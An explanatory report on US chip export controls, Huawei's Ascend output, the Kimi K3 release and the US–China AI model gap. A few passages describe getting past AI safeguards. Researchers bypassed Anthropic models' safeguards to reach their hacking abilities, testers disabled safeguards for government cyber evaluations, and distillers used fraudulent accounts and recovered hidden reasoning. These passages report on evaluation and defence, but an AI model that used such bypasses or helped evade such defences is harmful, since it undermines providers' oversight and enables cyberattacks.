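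Actual yields are a trade secret. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, a market commentary, cites a CNAS estimate from September 2026 that 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been the tightest bottleneck. It is hard to make because thousands of connections join the layers of each stack, and a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) thought SMIC would soon be able to print enough dies for millions of Ascend chips a year. But they expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

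### The rule of December 2024

BIS had restricted finished AI chips and some chipmaking equipment since 2022. On 2 December 2024 it went further into the supply chain, adding 140 organisations to the Entity List and placing new controls on HBM, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

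In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security said its new controls were meant to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs put the aims more bluntly in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, describing them as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing the development of its own semiconductor industry. The October 2022 chip rule had kept Nvidia's best products from Chinese buyers, while the 2024 package was meant to stop Chinese companies from making substitutes.

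HBM was a good target because nearly all of it came from three companies, but Huawei had time to prepare. Journalists had reported for months that the restriction was coming, and companies did not have to comply with parts of it until 31 December. Samsung, which had largely failed to sell its HBM to the makers of Western AI chips, shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. They put China's total foreign supply at 13 million stacks, most of which went to Huawei. A 910C holds 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight stacks of 16 gigabytes, so 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million chips.

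Huawei was on the Entity List and could not lawfully use TSMC, so it had ordered its processor dies using another Chinese company, Sophgo, as a front. Epoch puts the value of the wafers at about $500 million, and Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. Each 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for about 1.45 million chips, nearly the same number as the memory stockpile could supply. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies next to memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Much of what Huawei sold in 2025 as a Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips therefore came from Taiwan and South Korea.

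Patel and colleagues describe other gaps in the controls. The HBM rule covers only memory sold separately, and they reported that Asian distributors had sent HBM into China packaged with chips that didn't work. When the United States restricts a type of machine, Japan and the Netherlands may follow six months later or never, which gives Chinese factories time to order years' worth of equipment. The MATCH Act is meant to close this gap. BIS had also left CXMT off the Entity List, although memory was a main target of the rule and CXMT was China's best hope of making its own memory.

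### How Huawei made more chips than forecast

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would be unable to make a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. It will probably make more than that. Epoch's median estimate for the year is 1.5 million, and IDC's figure for the first half is 572,000, which would put the full year above 1.1 million at the same pace.

Huawei managed this mainly by designing a chip that doesn't need HBM. The Ascend 950PR appears to use cheaper, slower memory, similar to the kind in phones, which CXMT already makes in volume. Its bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C. Huawei intends it for "prefill", when a model processes the user's request before starting to answer. A chip can process all the words of a request together, reading the model from memory once for many words, so slow memory delays it less. Writing the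 answer needs far more bandwidth. For that work and for training, Huawei puts its scarce HBM into a second version, the 950DT, which has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second.

Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. They were wrong about how many chips Huawei could make without foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but partly right about the chips' limits, since about half of the 2026 total will be of a type that performs well on only part of the work these models require.

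### Turning Ascends into H100s

Estimates of Huawei's production also differ because they count different things. For 2025, McGuire reports a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 AI chips for all of China, and a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's total at 805,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely by Chinese factories, whereas Patel and colleagues included chips with TSMC dies. The 200,000 figure was much too low as a forecast of Huawei's deliveries, because IDC counted more than that in the first six months of the year.

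Some reports count dies and others count finished chips. Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025). Counting those dies as finished chips would considerably overstate the planned output.

Even an exact count of chips says little about computing power. To compare them, Epoch divides each chip's arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so one 950 equals 0.505 of an H100. The 910C has no 8-bit mode. Epoch compares it at 16 bits instead, and it comes to 76% of an H100, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Multiplying these ratios by Epoch's estimate of what Huawei will make in 2026 gives:

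| Chip and source of memory | Chips | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 950PR, slower memory | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C, stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 0.58 on average | 867,000 |

Epoch's own total for Huawei is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the computing power of 23 million H100s, or 3.9 per chip. Huawei would therefore make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but supply only about 4% as much computing power, or up to 6% within Epoch's margin of error. Epoch's least certain figures are for smuggled memory. It infers these from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls them "highly speculative".

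The same conversion shows that IDC's market shares are a poor guide to computing power. IDC didn't specify which Nvidia chips it counted, or whether they included smuggled ones. If all 678,000 were H20s, they would equal about 100,000 H100s, well below Huawei's total. B300s are each worth about 2.4 H100s at 8 bits, so the same number of them would equal about 1.6 million H100s, several times Huawei's total. Hardly any H200s had reached China by July, so most of the 678,000 must have been other models.

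H100-equivalents overstate Huawei's training capacity, because CANN, the company's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature and leaves more of the hardware idle. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100. However, H100-equivalents probably understate the 950DT's value for running finished models, since it has more memory bandwidth than an H100. Epoch assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, at which both chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar.

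Jensen Huang has argued that China could make up for weak chips by connecting four or ten times as many of them, since it has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* responds that China makes worse chips and fewer of them. By Epoch's figures, it takes nearly seven Huawei 950s to match the computing speed of one Nvidia B300 at 4-bit precision, the fastest setting on both chips, and Huawei doesn't make seven times as many chips as Nvidia.

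Huawei is better at connecting chips than at making them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips that can all exchange data at full speed, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. Huawei's newer design joins 8,192, but chips at opposite ends of that system must share slower connections. Whether the extra size makes up for the slower connections depends on how well the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show this.

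### Horinger and the shares of world computing power

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives more direct evidence of how much computing power Chinese chips provide. Epoch AI's researchers measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much heat it could remove, and from that how much electricity the chips could use and how many there were. Xataka reports the estimate as about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. At 0.76 H100s each, the 910Cs alone are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the whole site at the equivalent of 81,000.

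Horinger's computing power grew from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 by early 2028. Epoch reported in November 2026 that Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Colossus 2, which is also growing, would then have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s.

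China has a bigger site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, also from 910Cs. That is still only about a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power. Electricity doesn't seem to limit either site, though China's chips need more of it for the same amount of computing. Xataka, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply would do about 40% as much computing.

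Epoch used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The 10% includes chips China makes itself but not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on Chinese computing clusters cover only systems that researchers have verified and are best read as a lower bound. China's real share may therefore be larger, but it would have to be several times larger to exceed the US share.

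On paper, Huawei has become China's largest source of new computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei overtook Nvidia in the year when official Nvidia exports were paused. But Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought earlier, smuggled in or rented. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the computing power available to China in 2027, according to ServerNews.

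### Signs that Chinese companies are switching

DeepSeek tried and failed to train R2 on Ascend chips in 2025, but in December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950s already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. It plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. Those chips would provide as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s, the same as all of Horinger today. The site could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. That schedule depends on Huawei's production, because the site would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

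DeepSeek plans to use these chips only for inference. Training is harder to move to them, because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks and one software fault can stop them all. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices Are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found that Zhipu was the only notable laboratory to have documented training a model on Ascends. Others may have done so too, since many laboratories don't disclose their hardware.

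Chinese officials have encouraged the shift to domestic chips. Besides limiting imports of Nvidia's chips, regulators have told new data-centre projects that receive state money to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites. IDC says government agencies and telecoms companies are among the buyers of Chinese accelerators. TrendForce reports that central and local governments have also pressed chipmakers to expand advanced production. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has reportedly begun making 7-nanometre chips with Huawei's involvement.

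Forecasts of China's supply of computing power depend mostly on how much memory is available for its chips. Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it could make chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's expected output that year. This estimate is pessimistic because it excludes smuggling and the slower memory Huawei relied on in 2026. In a very optimistic case, in which China's HBM capacity grows to 18 times its size by the end of 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, still less than a fifth of the output Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

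In September 2026 Huawei announced that the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. In the longer term, it hopes to match the density of a more advanced process without EUV machines by stacking two layers of transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and doesn't plan to use the technique in Ascend chips until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans stacked chips for 2028, made on a much finer process.

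### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency or slow it down?

Building a domestic chip industry was Chinese national policy long before the American controls on AI chips began in 2022, so the controls can't have created that ambition. In 2014 the state set up a national semiconductor investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. The next year, the industrial plan *Made in China 2025* set a target of 70% domestic supply for core components and basic materials by 2025. Huawei had also released its first Ascend chips, made by TSMC, by 2019.

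The export controls seem to have made Huawei work harder at manufacturing. According to Patel and colleagues, it bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei would have had little reason to do this if it could still order chips from TSMC, but it had lost that access in 2020, so the purchases may be a delayed effect of that earlier ban more than of the 2022 rule. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, dates Huawei's central role in the state's chip effort to the American sanctions of 2019.

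The Big Fund's growth is less clear evidence. Its second round, in 2019, was about 47% larger than the first, and its third, 344 billion yuan in May 2024, was about 69% larger than the second. Spending accelerated after 2022, but it was already rising. The 2019 round also came after the first American measures against Huawei, so it isn't a clean baseline.

Critics of the controls argue that they create demand for Huawei's chips. Huang has said that Washington made Nvidia cede a $50 billion market to Huawei, and he called DeepSeek's move to Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America. On the critics' view, laboratories that have to switch find faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei fixes them, which makes the chips easier for the next customer to use. Nvidia built CUDA's advantage in much the same way, by working with American laboratories. Epoch expects Huawei to stay behind and thinks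 this process has barely begun, but considers it a plausible way for Huawei to improve faster than its chips' specifications suggest.

Defenders of the controls point to how few chips Huawei can make. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every die SMIC could print, instead of the 300,000 they expected. McGuire said that even if Huawei multiplied its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's computing power. Both conclude that the controls are working and should be tightened.

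The two sides are partly talking about different controls. The ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while the restrictions on machines and memory limit how many chips it can sell. Huang could be right about the chip ban even if the December 2024 rule held Huawei back. The critics' argument for selling H200s to China therefore gives no reason to sell it lithography machines too.

Without export controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought mostly Nvidia chips, as they did before 2022 and as many still do when they can get them. Huawei would probably have kept designing its Ascend chips and had TSMC make them on its best processes. The controls have therefore probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have had, but with much more of it made at home. People who argue over whether the controls "worked" often consider only one of these effects.

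China is further behind in technologies that are more tightly controlled, which suggests that controls slow it down more than they spur it on. It has no working substitute in EUV lithography, where the controls are tightest. In memory, where CXMT could still buy many foreign tools, China has come within a few years of the leaders in ordinary products and has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200. The United States doesn't control most of the bonding machines that Huawei needs for LogicFolding, so China can import what it wants, and it also has strong packaging companies. But American officials targeted the technologies that were hardest to replace, so China would probably have been furthest behind in lithography even without the controls.

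A Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions on computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but he had a commercial interest in saying so. Beijing's requests in the 2025 trade talks are better evidence. Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Patel and colleagues, and a government would be unlikely to bargain for the removal of a restriction it regarded as a helpful push towards self-reliance.

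McGuire also misjudged China's refusal of the H20, which he thought was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. When the United States offered the H200, Beijing kept most of those out too. The Institute for Progress had predicted more accurately that China would protect demand for Huawei's chips whatever the United States sold. Beijing apparently wants foreign memory more than foreign processors, because the memory helps Huawei while the processors compete with it.

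This evidence covers only the years up to 2026. The critics' most serious claim is that in the 2030s, a Chinese industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers might become both competitive and impossible to restrict. Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM over Huawei's Chinese supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, so the memory controls may already be near their greatest effect. But Epoch also expects Nvidia's chips to improve fast enough to preserve most of the overall gap.

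### Who was responding to whom

The case is good evidence that China responds to American moves. Huawei's memory stockpile, the front company at TSMC, the chip designed around slow memory and the stacking of transistors are hard to explain without American controls. China's leaders chose self-sufficiency for their own reasons, but American rules largely determined which problems Chinese engineers worked on and in what order. Some of this is ordinary evasion, which any company might attempt when it loses a supplier. The rules on state-funded data centres and Nvidia imports are government policy, so they are stronger evidence of an arms race.

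The United States responded to Huawei first by tightening export controls and then by loosening them. The December 2024 rule, which BIS wrote to hold back China's chip industry, cut off Huawei's supplies. A year later, concern about Huawei's progress helped persuade Trump to allow H200 sales, which were meant to take Huawei's customers.

Huawei is making more chips because Chinese companies can't rely on Nvidia, but Nvidia's expansion is hardly a response to Huawei's. Nvidia already has 25 times Huawei's output and still can't make as many chips as American companies want, so it would probably be expanding just as fast if Huawei's Ascend chips didn't exist.

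## Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the gap between Chinese and American models

The leading American AI companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The gap between their models is much smaller. On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which immediately took first place in one well-known ranking and third in another. Within a week, the White House accused Moonshot of copying an American model and of using Nvidia chips that the United States bars from China.

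### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. It is a mixture of experts that uses 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks at a time, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Moonshot published the parameters about ten days after the launch, as a 1.56-terabyte download. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 20 H100s just to hold the model. Chris McGuire pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that American firms make almost all the chips that can run it.

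K3 did best on Arena, a website where people compare two models' work without knowing which model produced each. It ranked first at building web pages and app interfaces, where its predecessor had ranked 18th. Voters preferred K3's work about 76% of the time, compared with roughly 58% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026) reports that K3 scored 57 and came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 overall.

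Axios wrote that China had "erased America's AI lead". The Nasdaq fell about 1%, according to The Week's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3, the Chinese AI model spooking Silicon Valley*. That reaction was mild compared with the one to DeepSeek's R1.

### The White House's accusations

David Sacks and McGuire both responded to K3 with positions they had held before it existed. Sacks, who had become co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called the release "concerning" and blamed blocked data centres, state regulations and proposals to make developers get approval before releasing powerful models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. McGuire concluded that China was becoming more reliant on American technology, and that the United States should cut off China's computing power.

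Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that the government could sanction foreign companies that stole American technology. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had used outputs from Fable to develop K3. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*.

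Moonshot needed a US licence to own such servers, but if it only rented the ones in Thailand, it may not have broken any rule in force at the time. McGuire later said the White House had stated that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand, though Kratsios had said only "likely".

*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that Kratsios published no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable's outputs in K3. Researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had had time to do so. Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for all users on 12 June because of a US export order and could not restore general access until the order ended on 30 June, so the model was unavailable for about half of the five weeks before K3's launch. Moonshot could have used older Claude models throughout that period.

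### How the gap has been measured

In April 2026 CAISI, the testing body in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI chose nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results with a method that psychologists use to compare students who have sat different exams. The probability that a model solves a task is

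p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated both from the record of which models had solved which tasks, gave the five fields equal weight, and converted ability to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800. The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 multiply the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 solves half the time.

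CAISI put V4 eight months behind because it scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek had suggested a gap of about two months in its own report. The estimates differ partly because CAISI and DeepSeek chose different tests.

| Test | Held out from developers | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | 99% | 94% | 96% |
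| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | No | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Yes | 79% | 63% | 46% |

Every leading model gets nearly all the mathematics problems right, so their scores there barely differ. V4 falls well behind on the two held-out tests, but it also does so on the hacking test, which CAISI built from a public collection of challenges, so the secrecy of the held-out questions doesn't explain the whole gap.

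CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, so it is harder to accuse it of picking tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. But counting hacking as much as mathematics was still a judgment call. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects a political agenda and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis's index shows a fairly steady one.

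Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

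Those results came from models that matched American systems of February 2026 or earlier. In April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen, and the institute warned that its figures didn't predict whether open models would match them. K3 was an early chance to find out, so UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release.

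In the main test, ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, with partial credit for intermediate steps. K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the best American models 76.2% on average, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The best American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 never did. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

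The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most each model could do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The assessment is preliminary, because K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. It doesn't state the lag in months, although McGuire read it as about six.

### Three per cent, six per cent or eight months

Other published figures make the two countries look almost level. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from 10 to 15% over the previous year. China Daily, a state newspaper, put the gap at about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

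Stanford's 2.7% figure comes from Arena, where the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, so it would be different if Arena had started its scale at another number. Voters also tend to ask for things they can judge quickly, such as a web page or a short text, and the best models may differ very little on those.

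Gaps in months are easier to interpret, but they depend on which models and tests the researchers choose.

| Source and period | Comparison | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
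| UK AISI, summer 2026 | Two open Chinese models and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

Developers can tune their models to public tests or accidentally train on the answers. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve a degraded version.

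The gap between open and closed models is also only roughly a gap between Chinese and American ones. The strongest open models are Chinese, but American companies release open models too, and Alibaba has kept its Qwen 4 closed.

All these studies date a model from its public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's article therefore adds about two months to the American lead, a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies can check.

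Models also improve more in some months than in others. Epoch's four-month gap between open and closed models in 2026 equals eight points on its index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. The gap measured in months could therefore shrink while the difference in ability stayed the same. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in his blog review *On Kimi K3* and estimates that K3 is at least four months behind, and probably six.

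By late November, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. K3 had scored 57 in July, but Artificial Analysis had since changed its tests, so the drop doesn't mean Moonshot's models got worse. Mozilla had estimated in September that open models lagged by three to six months, and Tom's Hardware thought the lag could grow to nine. ChinaTalk's December estimate is six to seven months for released models, or about nine after allowing for internal ones.

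### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Its model then doesn't have to find those answers by trial and error, which can take a lot of computing power. American companies use the method to make smaller versions of their own models, but their terms of service forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

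In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed roughly 13 million of them to MiniMax, which concentrated on programming, and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Moonshot allegedly used fraudulent accounts to collect coding, reasoning and computer-control data. In April a White House memorandum accused China of distillation on a massive scale. OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations. ChinaTalk describes a much larger campaign by Alibaba, reported in September, that involved 151 million exchanges on software engineering and other long tasks.

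The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a company learned from them. If each of Moonshot's contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 7 billion, less than 0.05% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is far too few to replace a model's initial training. But DeepSeek needed only a small set of examples to prepare V3 for the reasoning training that produced R1, so a few billion well-chosen tokens could be valuable.

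K3 itself provides some evidence. McGuire says it often identifies itself as Claude and writes much like Fable, and Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. A model could also learn to call itself Claude from conversations posted online, so this is suggestive at best. Anthropic is the main source for the detailed counts, and it competes with Moonshot and wants stricter controls.

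China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. The Chinese government had earlier attributed the country's progress to its own research, investment and international cooperation. The day after Kratsios's statement, Hamit wrote that Moonshot had not responded publicly. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, told The Week that distillation alone could not explain China's advances and that there was "real innovation going on".

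### How much of the near-parity distillation explains

Based on how AI models have improved with computing power in the past, the Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage should give American companies a lead of about 13 months. It estimated, partly from experiments in which DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, that distillation lets Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months. If the lead grows by the same amount with every doubling of the American advantage, distillation helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their computing power would.

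The institute's result matches the measured gap of six to seven months, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because anything else that helps a follower would also make the real gap smaller than 13 months. Chinese companies can read published research, hire people who know what worked, and buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the original price. ChinaTalk's article calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

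Better methods are the main rival explanation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives figures on how well Anthropic's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and rewards the model for doing tasks well. By this measure OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were about equal after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's o3 reached 149 with almost the same pretraining result. The 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 is more than twice Epoch's gap between open and closed models, if the two versions of the index are comparable.

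A large part of the recent progress therefore came from later training. Distillation should also help most at that stage, because a model's outputs show what it learned there. Mowshowitz judged K3 to be closer to the American models in later training than in pretraining, and K3 is better at making web pages than at hacking. Both are consistent with distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weak results in hacking and mathematics could point to distillation, though Moonshot may just have spent more effort on what customers pay for.

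Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, not just more computing power. ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Chinese engineers could find some of these better algorithms too. Moonshot claims that K3's design makes 2.5 times better use of computing power than its predecessor's.

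But finding new methods also takes computing power, since researchers have to try many that fail. Epoch's Anson Ho argues in ChinaTalk's article that there is little reason to expect companies with fewer chips to find them faster. OpenAI and Anthropic have also moved much of their computing into later training. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that later training's share of the two companies' combined computing rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026.

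Distillation has probably put Chinese models some months ahead of where they would otherwise be. Nobody has measured how many months, and half the expected American lead is a reasonable guess with little evidence behind it. Distillation doesn't seem to have produced a sudden leap, because K3's preliminary score on the Epoch index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

The American companies' new defences may soon provide better evidence. The companies hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect suspicious customers. Anthropic says this has cut the data that distillers can collect by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But Chinese resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also helps less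 with programming, because customers have to see the code and the commands the model runs. Chinese companies can test that code automatically and train on whatever works.

### From controlling chips to controlling models

While American companies worked to stop distillation, the US government briefly put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the same kind of "is-informed" letter it had used against Nvidia's H20. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

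Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The immediate cause was reportedly a warning from another American company. Researchers had found a way around the safeguards, which gave access to the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write attacks.

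The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department exempted Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

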